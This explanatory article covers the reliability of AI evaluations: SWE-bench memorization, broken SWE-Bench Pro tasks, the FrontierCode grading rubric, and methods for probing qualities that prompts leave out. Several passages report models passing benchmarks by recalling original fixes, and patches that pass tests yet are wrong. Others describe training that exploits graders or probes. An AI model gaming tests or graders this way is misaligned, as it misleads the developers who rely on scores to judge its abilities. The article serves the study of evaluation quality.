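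A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the missing requirement. SWE-bench uses public code, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human fix or details of the issue for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the Django web framework had added this parameter around version 4.1. A score that rises through memorization may not reflect better programming, and OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark.

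### Errors in both directions

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents with access to the code ran tests and investigated why models had failed, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the automated analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%, and it withdrew its recommendation.

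It sorted the problems into four groups:

| Fault | What is wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They enforce details of the code that the prompt does not specify | Good code fails |
| Underspecified prompt | It omits requirements that the tests enforce and nobody could reasonably infer | Good code fails |
| Low-coverage tests | They check only part of the requested feature | Incomplete code passes |
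| Misleading prompt | It contradicts the tests or points to the wrong behaviour | Code that follows the prompt fails |

Strict tests and underspecified prompts make models look worse than they are, while low-coverage tests make them look better. These errors can partly cancel in the total score, but that doesn't help a developer who wants to know what a model can do. They are also less likely to cancel if developers train or select models on the benchmark, because incomplete solutions that pass the tests get full reward and correct solutions that fail them get none.

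If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 72.6%. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least 7.7 points of its score came from broken tasks. With the engineers' figure of 34.1%, that minimum rises to 14.4 points. Low-coverage tests cannot explain all of these points, because they were the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks according to the agents' review and 9.4% according to the engineers. The model must therefore have passed some tasks with other faults, perhaps by guessing the expected detail or remembering the original code.

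Broken tasks also can't account for more than 34 of the 57 points by which the score rose, even if models went from failing all of them to passing all of them. At least 23 points must have come from tasks in which OpenAI found no fault, and probably more, since models surely passed some of the broken tasks at the start and still fail some now.

OpenAI's audits were better suited to finding unfair failures than undeserved passes. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that a model had trouble with, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy. The filter for SWE-Bench Pro relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't include bad patches that passed. The engineers, who weren't involved in that filtering, reported low coverage more than twice as often as the agents did.

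### When bad code passes

Wang, Pradel and Liu looked for the opposite error by applying stricter checks to all 877 passing patches that three AI coding tools had produced on SWE-bench Verified.

The researchers' first check used the projects' existing tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix changed, and a patch can easily break something that another file covers. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed at least one that the human fix passed. They ignored failures that were only about coding conventions, such as trailing spaces. The tools' scores fell by 4.5 points on average.

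For the second check, they built a program called PatchDiff, which searches for any difference in behaviour between an AI patch and the human one. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the project's tests to find functions that the patches affect and that developers test directly.
2. It gives a language model both patches and the relevant code, and requests a test that one patch passes and the other fails.
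3. It runs the test, and if the test fails under both patches, it sends the result back to the language model for repair.
4. It runs each surviving test 20 times under each patch, to discard tests whose results vary by chance.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 definitely incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

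Half of the 22 incorrect patches resolved the issue but broke something unrelated, as CodeStory's patch did in SymPy. Six worked only for some inputs. Three made unnecessary changes. One of these repeated a line of Django code, which added every item to a list twice. The last two contained plain coding errors.

Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate from this sample that 11% of passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the tools' scores by 6.2 or 6.4 points (the paper gives both figures). The 11% is closer to a minimum than a best guess, because they left two thirds of the sample undecided. They also describe the issue texts as underspecified, which may be why so many cases were hard to settle. If an issue doesn't specify how to handle an unusual input, two patches can handle it differently without either being clearly wrong.

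The AI patches were also more likely to do too much than too little. In 21 of the 77 cases, the difference came from something the patch added, such as an extra check for a special case, and in only 4 from something it left out. An extra check can make code safer, but it also gives maintainers more to read and may conflict with what users want. SWE-bench's tests don't penalise it unless it breaks something.

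Their inflation of about 6 points is much smaller than METR's 24-point gap, although the two studies cover different models. Two likely reasons are that maintainers also reject working code for its quality, and that they know what a feature is for and may notice functional mistakes that a generated test misses. Neither study looked specifically for security holes, so neither measures how much working code is unsafe.

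### Grading whether code is fit to merge

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and a separate set of guidelines covers testing and style.

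The prompts are deliberately short, but the grading covers much more than they mention. The grader runs ordinary tests and checks how many files and lines the patch changes. It also runs the model's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there does not detect the bug. A language model grades readability and design against written criteria. Another language model can adapt the reference tests to the names in the patch, so that good code doesn't fail over a name like `get_annotation`.

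Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse the patch if it failed them. The rest affect only the score. One way to write the score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the patch fails any blocker} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the patch meets criterion *i* and 0 if it does not, and $w_i$ is the weight that the maintainer gave that criterion. Each model attempts every task several times. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of a later version, puts the number at five. If two of the five attempts fail a blocker and the other three meet criteria worth 80% of the weight, the average is 48%. A score of 48% therefore does not mean that 48% of patches were mergeable. Since no patch can score more than 1, the share that passed every blocker must be at least as high as the score,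 and here it is 60%.

In one task graded this way, the model has to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to a C++ tool and use it for every warning in the code. The function prints warnings to the standard error stream. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly to the error stream. The output is identical to that of the preferred version, so no test of the program's behaviour could distinguish them. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go to the file. The maintainer made this a blocker, and the patch scored zero.

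Some programmers would call that harsh. The task description did not say how to handle multi-line warnings, and a hidden requirement that fails working code resembles the faults OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. Whether it is a fault depends on whether a competent programmer could infer the requirement from the task and the code, and people will disagree about that. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. A fixed list of criteria makes grading more consistent, but it also makes one maintainer's preferences the permanent standard.

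To address this problem, Lu and colleagues required each task's author to write a valid solution that differed from the reference, and to loosen the criteria if that solution failed. The author also had to try to pass with a lazy or deliberately wrong solution. Lu and colleagues report a rate of undeserved passes 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, though elsewhere they apply the same figure to both kinds of error. Parts of the grading still depend on language-model judges, which have their own biases.

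### FrontierCode 2.0 and current scores

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) goes further in grading what the prompt leaves out. It has 43% more blockers and a group of "thoroughness" criteria for requirements that a model should be able to infer. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a similar part nearby has the same bug, a thorough programmer would fix both.

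The new version also includes security patches. While Cognition was checking its tasks, an AI agent found a vulnerability in code that a project had already accepted, so a maintainer's approval evidently doesn't guarantee security either. Cognition reported the vulnerability to the maintainers. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the project's original change.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop (points) |
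|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The two leading models lost about 10 points each and the others lost between 19 and 27, so models that had scored close together are now far apart. Stricter criteria may explain part of the drop, but the tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average. The drop therefore does not measure the effect of unstated requirements alone.

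*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November 2026 with 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Gemini ran at a medium effort setting and Fable at a very high one. But more effort does not always raise the score. At its maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting below.

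### Does training on tests make code worse?

The studies of SWE-bench compare test results with a stricter standard, but none follows one model through training. They can therefore show that scores overstate quality, but not that optimisation lowers it, as happened when Flow-GRPO turned an image model's pictures into flat drawings. Apart from experiments in which researchers deliberately plant a shortcut, the closest evidence for code comes from a model that Cognition trained, and it suggests the opposite.

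Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes further reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, an existing model. The reward for each attempt was

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where $S$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it did not, $C$ is what the attempt cost to run, and $\lambda_e$ sets how heavily cost counts at effort level *e*. Nothing in the formula refers separately to readability or conventions. Yet the score on FrontierCode 1.1 rose from 44.2% to 50.0%. On Terminal-Bench 4, where hidden tests do the grading, it rose by the same 5.8 points, from 21.5% to 27.3%. By these measures, the model's code became more mergeable as it became more successful at passing tests.

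However, "succeeded" may mean more than passing tests. Cognition says that it added training tasks on following instructions and used earlier versions of SWE-2 to repeatedly strengthen its programs for checking solutions. Some of those programs may have graded qualities that SWE-bench doesn't measure. If they did, the result would be weak evidence about training on ordinary tests.

Cognition also made the benchmark and may have trained SWE-2 on similar tasks. FrontierCode 2.0 is a partial check because it came out a month after SWE-2. SWE-2 still scores 6.2 points higher there than Kimi K3, its starting point, so the improvement looks real. But it drops from third to sixth among the eight models, behind three that it beat on version 1.1. Either SWE-2 does less well on larger tasks, or version 1.1 overstated how strong it was relative to its rivals.

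## How to probe for qualities a prompt leaves out

The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR could identify what the tests didn't cover because they knew their projects. A developer with a short prompt and a rising score often has no such expert to ask, and must first work out which unstated qualities might have changed. A probe is a question or measurement that targets one of those qualities and is applied in the same way to outputs from before and after a change. For example, a probe for pictures of benches could be the question "Is the background bare?"

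Probing takes four steps, which researchers have mostly tested separately.

| Step | Start with | End with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List candidate qualities | The prompt, similar prompts and sample outputs | Qualities that someone can check | Overlooking qualities that matter only sometimes |
| 2. Compare outputs without a checklist | Outputs from before and after, mixed together | New qualities and clearer definitions | Noticing only what is easy to describe |
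| 3. Measure each quality | Fresh outputs and one question per quality | A rate before and after, with its uncertainty | An unreliable rater, or chance |
| 4. Test the grader | Outputs spoiled or altered on purpose | Qualities that the grader ignores or penalises | Edits that change more than intended |

### Listing candidate qualities

For their experiments on underspecified prompts, Yang and colleagues drew up lists of requirements for travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of code. They collected published prompts for these tasks, including some from Anthropic and Google, and had GPT-4o extract the requirements. They also had GPT-4o brainstorm ways an answer could fail. Finally, they did an error analysis, in which three smaller models answered sample requests and GPT-4o criticised the answers and suggested requirements the prompts had left out.

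After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 117 candidate requirements. They discarded any that were too specific, such as a rule that a product description must explain how the features improve karaoke. Three people then each chose up to ten important requirements per task, and the researchers kept every requirement that at least one person chose. That left 20 requirements per task, or 60 in all. Keeping a requirement that only one person chose makes sense at this stage, because users also disagree about what matters and a later step can drop a quality that never changes.

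Of the 60 requirements, 25 came from error analysis, 21 from existing prompts and 14 from brainstorming. Only 3 of the 21 from existing prompts applied just some of the time, as a visa reminder does, compared with 21 of the other 39. Without being told to, models met requirements from existing prompts almost perfectly in 65% of cases, compared with 22% for those from error analysis. Error analysis starts from mistakes, which explains some of this difference. Still, a developer who copies a checklist from somebody else's prompt will mostly be checking things that already work.

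For the bench pictures, existing prompts might be the longer ones that designers write, which often specify a setting and a time of day. Brainstorming means asking how a picture could contain a bench and still disappoint. Error analysis means looking at the pictures, and the developer has to decide how many. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the number of outputs, $N$, that someone must inspect to discover a problem with probability $p_s$:

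$$N = \frac{\log(1-p_s)}{\log(1-p_{\text{relevant}}\;p_{\text{violated}}\;p_{\text{noticed}})}$$

Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of requests, the model violates it in half of those, and the reader always notices. The problem is then visible in 10% of outputs, and the reader needs to read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the reader notices only half the violations, that number rises to 59. Many developers read five or six outputs after each change, so they will miss most problems of this kind.

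Each requirement then needs a validator, an automatic check that decides whether an output meets it. Some validators were short Python programs. For the rest, one language model wrote a step-by-step plan for checking the requirement and another carried it out. A person reviewed 1,095 of the resulting verdicts and agreed with 95.6%. The sample contained equal numbers of passes and failures where possible, so a validator that passed everything could not have looked accurate.

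These validators count a requirement as met when it doesn't apply, which can hide a large change. Suppose one trip in five crosses a border, and after an update only half the answers about those trips mention visas, where all of them did before. The overall pass rate falls only from 100% to 90%. Counting only the answers the requirement applies to would show the full drop to 50%.

### Letting differences suggest themselves

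A list made in advance contains only the qualities somebody thought of. The second step is to show people unlabeled outputs from before and after the change, side by side and in random order, and ask them to say in their own words what differs and which they prefer.

Hiding the prompt at first helps, because someone who has just read "a photo of a bench" may check for the bench and stop there. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, prompt-match scores rose while the backgrounds emptied. But a person who hasn't seen the prompt can't know that a fine drawing doesn't satisfy a request for a photo, so a second look with the prompt visible is also useful.

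Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, kept the prompt visible and instead used labels to separate the two kinds of flaw. They had 112 annotators mark, label and briefly describe the flaws in 30,096 generated images. A "misalignment" contradicts the prompt, such as green eyes when the prompt asked for blue. An "artifact" is wrong whatever the prompt, such as a distorted eye. The instructions ruled out comments like "looks wrong" and required visible evidence, such as a sixth finger on the left hand. Annotators then scanned each image a second time for missed flaws.

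Annotation took about 1,085 hours, or roughly two minutes per image. When 16 other people marked the 1,151 test images again, they agreed with the first group fairly well on whether an image contained an artifact (F1 of 0.79) but poorly on exactly where it was (0.28). The written descriptions and overall counts are therefore more dependable for probing than the precise outlines.

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, automate the comparison for text. Their system compares two models' answers to the same prompts, so it could equally compare two versions of one model. It works in three stages:

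1. GPT-4o reads 20 pairs of answers in batches of five and proposes qualities on which they differ, each with a low and a high end, such as "formal" to "friendly".
2. Two cheaper language models judge which answer in each pair is higher on each quality. Both judge every pair in both orders, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as a tie.
3. The system finds pairs in which these qualities fail to reveal which model wrote which answer, and GPT-4o looks for further differences there.

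For each pair of answers, $\nu$ is 1 if the first model's answer is higher on a quality, −1 if it is lower and 0 if they tie. The average of $\nu$ over all pairs measures how consistently the models differ on that quality. VibeCheck drops qualities with an average difference below 0.05 and those on which the two judges barely agree. The first threshold is lenient. If the first model is friendlier in 30 of 100 pairs, the second in 20, and the rest are ties, the average is 0.10. That passes easily, but it is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero, so it could well be chance.

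Dunlap and colleagues checked VibeCheck against human judgment by running it on answers from ChatGPT and from humans that 200 annotators had already compared. The annotators had found ten differences, and the paper counts eight of them as matched by VibeCheck. Some of the matches are loose. For example, the paper pairs "cautious to give advice" with the annotators' finding that ChatGPT's answers contained less bias and harmful content. VibeCheck missed that ChatGPT may invent facts, arguably the most important difference on the list, and that ChatGPT sticks to the literal question while people infer what the asker meant. A model can describe tone and layout from the text alone, but it may not have the knowledge needed to recognise an invented fact.

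VibeCheck is better at finding how models' answers differ than at finding which differences people care about. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the qualities it found identified which model wrote an answer 80% of the time, against 72% for ten qualities that GPT-4o had listed in advance. Both sets predicted users' preferences only about 60% of the time. VibeCheck is most useful when the usual score can't separate two models. On mathematics problems that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had both solved, language-model judges preferred GPT-4o's answer 76% of the time. VibeCheck found that Llama explained its steps in excessive detail, and that answers with this quality tended to lose.

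### Criteria that appear during grading

People often don't know their own criteria until they see outputs that break them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria into automatic checks. They gave the practitioners a task in which a model picked out well-known names from 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. While grading the model's answers good or bad, five practitioners wanted to add criteria for new kinds of bad answer, and the same five changed what their existing criteria meant. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

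For example, two participants at first failed any answer that included anything but proper nouns. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. That change may have been sensible, but it moved the standard towards what the model was already doing. In a before-and-after comparison, such a shift could hide a decline. Someone who grades the old bench pictures on Monday and the new ones on Tuesday may be used to blank backgrounds by Tuesday afternoon.

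Shuffling the two sets together prevents this. It also helps to settle the definitions on one batch, then grade a fresh batch without changing them. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because new outputs keep raising new questions. Participants in their study had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the study can't show whether longer practice would have helped. Each comparison still needs a fixed definition, even if the next comparison uses a better one.

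People can also agree on a criterion but mean different things by it. All the participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the answers. One meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another accepted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the "#" character, and only the second person's grades matched it.

Human choices seem to improve the list. For a product-description task, Shankar and colleagues chose four criteria themselves and used 16 graded outputs to select a check for each. The four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while nine checks from a fully automatic system caught 49%. Each set also failed 39% of the good descriptions, so neither was ready to use without further work.

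### Measuring one quality at a time

Once a quality is defined, a rater can look for it without seeing the prompt. For example, in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, a vision-language model answers four yes-or-no questions about every test image: whether the scene has warm sunset light, whether it has cold overcast light, whether the background is plain with no scenery, and whether the image looks like a vintage film photograph. The result for each question is the average probability of "yes".

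*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* needed these questions because it trains image generators with the help of a critic, a model that finds an error in a picture and writes a fuller prompt to correct it. The fuller prompt usually adds scenery or lighting that the user never requested. To see whether the generator would pick up the critic's taste, the researchers planted one. They told the critic to include sunset light, cold light or a vintage look in every rewrite. They then compared their own training method, Hindsight Twins, with others, including one that contrasts the critic's rewrite with a description of the faulty picture in the user's words. These are the results for the generator FLUX.2-klein with the vintage look:

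| Training | GenEval 2 score | Vintage look |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 3.8% |
| Contrast with the user's words | 28.5 | 94.2% |
| Hindsight Twins | 24.4 | 2.7% |

A developer who chose by GenEval 2 score would have picked the model that makes nearly every image look like an old photograph. The researchers tested eight combinations of generator and planted style. In six of them, the same method raised the GenEval 2 score while the planted style spread to between 57% and 99% of images. In the other two, the score fell, so it does sometimes reflect this kind of damage.

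The probe also detected a change that nobody had introduced deliberately. With an ordinary critic, Hindsight Twins raised the share of plain backgrounds from 62% to 76% in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The paper presents this as keeping backgrounds clean, since the competing methods added scenery that wasn't requested. Someone who wanted a bench in a park might consider it a loss. The probe measures only the size of a change, so people still have to judge whether the change is acceptable.

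A detector can also measure a quality, without anyone having to ask a question about it. When Zhang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on UnifiedReward alone, they also ran a fake-image detector on the results. Its average probability that an image was a real photograph fell from 0.211 to 0.149 as the pictures became more like illustrations. The starting value was already low, so only the change is informative.

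Raters should be tested before anyone relies on them. For the four questions, a second vision-language model rated 12,000 of the images again, and its verdicts matched the first model's 98% of the time on sunset light and 94% on plain backgrounds. Broader questions, such as whether an image contains any artifact, are much harder. Zhang and colleagues found that on images in which annotators had seen no artifact, GPT-5.4 was right only 12% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro only 8%. Yet both models had F1 scores of about 0.73 for detecting artifacts, close to the 0.79 for people, because about 59% of the images in the full collection contained one. If the test images have the same mix, reporting an artifact in every image would score about 0.74.

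### Deciding whether a change is real

Suppose a developer generates pictures of 200 everyday objects, one each, before and after training. A rater finds bare backgrounds in 24 of the first set and 48 of the second, or 12% and 24%. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives

$$z = \frac{0.24-0.12}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.12\times 0.88}{200}+\dfrac{0.24\times 0.76}{200}}} \approx 3.2$$

If training had changed nothing, a probe's $z$ would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time by chance. With 20 independent probes, the probability that at least one would do so is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of probes. For 20 probes, that gives 0.25% each and raises the threshold to a $z$ of about 3.0, which the bare backgrounds just pass.

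The results pass only narrowly, so a repeat could fail. If the true rates are 12% and 24%, the difference between the models would exceed the corrected threshold only about 56% of the time with 200 new pictures from each, and about 93% of the time with 400. A probe that finds nothing in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. The probe also needs new pictures if the developer thought of it after noticing bare backgrounds in the first set, because those pictures suggested what to look for.

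Matching pictures one to one makes the test more sensitive. Suppose both models start from the same prompts and the same random noise. Of the objects, 20 have bare backgrounds both times, 4 only before training and 28 only after, so the totals are still 24 and 48. The test now uses only the 32 objects that changed, and $z$ becomes $(28-4)/\sqrt{28+4}$, or about 4.2. Several pictures from one prompt tend to resemble one another, so treating four pictures each of 50 objects as 200 independent results makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

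Rater errors usually shrink the difference. If $p$ is the true share of bare backgrounds, the rater reports

$$q = f + (s-f)\,p$$

where $s$ is the share of bare backgrounds it recognises and $f$ is the share of other pictures it wrongly calls bare. With $s$ at 95% and $f$ at 5%, a true rise of 12 points appears as 10.8. If the rater had GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate for artifacts, 88%, the same rise would appear as at most 1.4 points, and 200 pictures could not reveal it. The formula assumes the rater makes the same errors on both sets. If training also changes the style of the pictures, the error rates may change too, so a person should check some verdicts from each set.

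A reliable $z$ shows only that backgrounds became barer. To find out whether the pictures got worse, the developer can show people matched pairs in which the background changed and ask which picture they prefer.

### Testing the grader with spoiled outputs

The first three steps are for finding damage that has already happened. Testing the grader can reveal likely damage before training starts, because optimisation tends to change whatever the grader rewards.

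One test is to submit outputs that satisfy the prompt as the grader reads it but that nobody would want. For "a photo of a bench", these might include a bench pasted on grey, a clip-art bench, and the same picture submitted four times. If they score as well as good photographs, the score doesn't depend on the qualities the prompt leaves out. AlpacaEval failed this kind of test when Zheng and colleagues submitted their irrelevant replies, and Cognition requires people who write FrontierCode tasks to run a similar one.

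A more precise test uses pairs that differ in a single quality, like Hong and colleagues' clean and flawed images or the recoloured photographs in *Guidance Matters*. A developer could take 100 bench pictures, replace each background with plain grey and compare the scores. If the scores fall, the grader offers some protection against losing the backgrounds. If they stay the same, the backgrounds may still drift, but the grader isn't pushing them either way. If they rise, training will probably favour bare backgrounds.

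Even a small rise matters, because training with a weak KL penalty can magnify it enormously. The size of this effect varies, so the test is better for ranking risks than for predicting how many backgrounds will end up bare.

An edit can change more than the quality being tested. Cutting out a bench may leave a hard edge that is easier for the detector to pick up. A control edit, such as moving the same bench to a different park, leaves a similar edge without making the background bare. Comparing the two edits gives a fairer estimate of the effect of a bare background.

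Because the researchers planted the styles in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, they knew which change to expect and could test both the grader and the probes. If the probe for vintage film had failed to register the style in a set of pictures that was 94% vintage, it would have been useless for detecting subtler changes.

### Choosing where to spend effort

The methods differ greatly in cost, and the evidence for each covers only certain kinds of change.

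| Method | Cost | What it has found | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement lists (Yang and colleagues) | Up to 20 minutes of selection per person; over 1.5 million model calls across the experiments | A GPT-4o update made skimmable answers 48% less likely | Each check needs human validation |
| Automatic comparison (Dunlap and colleagues) | Four judge calls per pair and quality, so 20,000 for 500 pairs and ten qualities | Differences in tone, format and detail | Results vary between runs; missed invented facts |
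| Grading by developers (Shankar and colleagues) | Up to 40 minutes with the tool per person | Rules that were missing from the prompt | Standards shift during grading |
| Marking flaws by hand (Zhang and colleagues) | About two minutes per image | Artifacts, apart from prompt mismatches | People disagree on location |
| Fixed questions (*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*) | One model call per image and question | Planted lighting and film styles; plainer backgrounds | Covers only the questions chosen |
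| Spoiled or altered outputs | Low if software makes the edits | Scorers that favour vivid colour or overlook bent limbs | Doesn't show whether users mind |

Reading outputs is the obvious first step. One practitioner who had chosen criteria before grading wished EvalGen had made everyone look at 20 examples first. By the formula for $N$, reading 20 outputs gives an 88% chance of seeing a problem that affects one output in ten, but only an 18% chance of seeing one that affects one in a hundred. For rare failures with serious consequences, such as dangerous travel advice, writing requests designed to trigger the failure is better than reading more ordinary answers.

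Fixed questions take little effort to repeat after every training run. Human marking takes far more, so it makes sense to save it for checking the automatic raters and deciding close cases. For code, a maintainer's review can cover both the second and third steps, because the reviewer notices the problem and judges whether it matters.

### What probes miss

Even a long list of qualities to probe for leaves some out. Most probes also examine one output at a time, so they can't detect a loss of variety. Detecting that loss requires comparing pictures with one another, as Chen and colleagues did for faces and layouts.

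Writing new questions for each image avoids some of the limits of a fixed list. *DynEval* uses the prompt as context to build a scene graph, which lists the objects in an image and the relations between them. It then writes questions about the realism and structure of each object and relation, and scores the answers from 1 to 5. This could reveal a defect that nobody had thought to list, such as a bent armrest. But because the questions are based on what is in the image, a blank wall leads to few of them, so the method seems better suited to finding badly drawn objects than missing ones.

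A rater can also miss the same flaws as the grader, especially if both models were trained on similar data. GPT-4o, for example, seems to share HPS's bias toward saturated colour, so it would be a poor choice for checking HPS. Using two raters from different companies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since both could have learned the same bias from the same web images. Human checks on a sample are the best protection, if people rate each quality separately instead of giving only an overall mark.

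A probe becomes less informative once developers optimise against it. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to detect flaws, used its reports to guide an image editor, and then ran the same detector on the edited pictures. It found 38% fewer flaws. Two people also compared these pictures with ones the same editor made without the reports. They saw no difference in 87% of pairs, preferred the guided version in 10% and the other in 3%. The two results have different baselines, so they don't contradict each other. But the detector's count alone can't show how much of the 38% reduction a person would notice, because the editor was working from that detector's reports.

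The same applies to training. A developer who finds bare backgrounds may add the background probe to the reward, and the model may then learn to put a meaningless strip of green behind every bench. Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that any learned score will eventually stop tracking quality if a model is optimized against it hard enough. Choosing the training run with the best probe results also optimizes against the probes, though less strongly. Merging a probe with the main score also requires someone to decide how much each counts, and the result of Wang and colleagues' corrected score depended on one such constant.

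Developers can divide the probes into two groups before training, using the first to guide the work and saving the second for the end. If scores improve on the first group and decline on the second, the model has probably learned to satisfy the probes in the first group. Each use of the second group makes it a little less independent, so long projects need new probes, which developers can find by looking for differences in the outputs again.

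## Stating more requirements: what it fixes and what it costs

When a probe reveals a quality that a prompt leaves out, the obvious remedy is to add that quality to the prompt, the grading or both. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of adding requirements to the prompt. They used their 60 requirements, 20 each for travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of code. In the main comparisons, each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements, but they checked every answer against all 20, so they could compare how often models met the same requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't.

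### What models do without being told

The first comparison covered Llama 3.3 70B, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and o3-mini. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply only to some requests. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case.

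Models also met unstated requirements less consistently. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the share of stated ones. Editing the rest of the prompt had a similar effect, so a developer could lose the visa reminders by adding a sentence about something else. Among requirements that didn't conflict with one another, the standard deviation of success rates across prompts was 0.8 points when they were stated and 7.1 or 7.9 points when they weren't (the paper gives both figures).

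These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Yang and colleagues later added two tasks, health advice and lesson plans, and report that the results also hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the new tasks, models met 83.6% of stated requirements and 59.5% of unstated ones, and large declines after updates were again about twice as common for unstated requirements. This replication is useful, but it comes from the same team, and its newest model is more than a year old. Current models may infer more unstated requirements, since o3-mini already inferred more than Llama did, but they don't infer all of them. The best score on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades many things its prompts omit, was still below 50% in November 2026, though task difficulty explains part of that.

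### The cost of a long list

Listing every requirement keeps a prompt from omitting any, but models may then meet each one less reliably. Yang and colleagues tested prompts that stated 1, 5, 10 or 19 requirements. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one stated. With 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

Some requirements conflict. For example, an explanation of code is harder to make accessible to a beginner when it must also describe every library the code depends on. In about 11% of pairs, one requirement lowered the other's success rate by more than 5%. Other losses had no obvious cause. The rate at which Llama mentioned whether transport was available fell by 63.9%, although nothing else in the prompt seemed to rule it out. Yang and colleagues conclude that models miss some instructions when there are many.

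Their averages suggest that listing every requirement, which they call an "anti-pattern", can still meet more requirements in total than listing half. On the two added tasks, models met stated requirements 95.0% of the time when the prompt stated one and 78.5% when it stated 19. With ten of 20 requirements stated, an answer would meet about 14.3 of them (10 × 0.836 for the stated ones + 10 × 0.595 for the unstated ones). With 19 stated, it would meet about 15.5 (19 × 0.785 + 0.595). The comparison is rough, because the averages may come from slightly different sets of models.

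### Stating only what needs stating

Yang and colleagues' alternative is to search for the most useful subset. Their optimiser treats each requirement as a switch, $r_i$, which is 1 if the prompt states the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. It then looks for

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r\in\{0,1\}^n} f(r)$$

where $f(r)$ is the average success rate on all the requirements, including those the prompt leaves out. The optimiser can therefore drop a sentence from the prompt without dropping the requirement from the grading. It gains nothing by omitting a requirement that the model then ignores, unless the shorter prompt helps enough with the others.

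With 19 requirements there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible prompts. The optimiser tried nine, using earlier results to choose the next. It started from prompts that gave Llama 3.3 19 requirements, raised the average success rate by 3.8 points and made the prompts more than 40% shorter. A second optimiser, which rewrote the prompts using the same checks, gained 5.8 points. The paper's headline gain of 4.8% is the average of the two.

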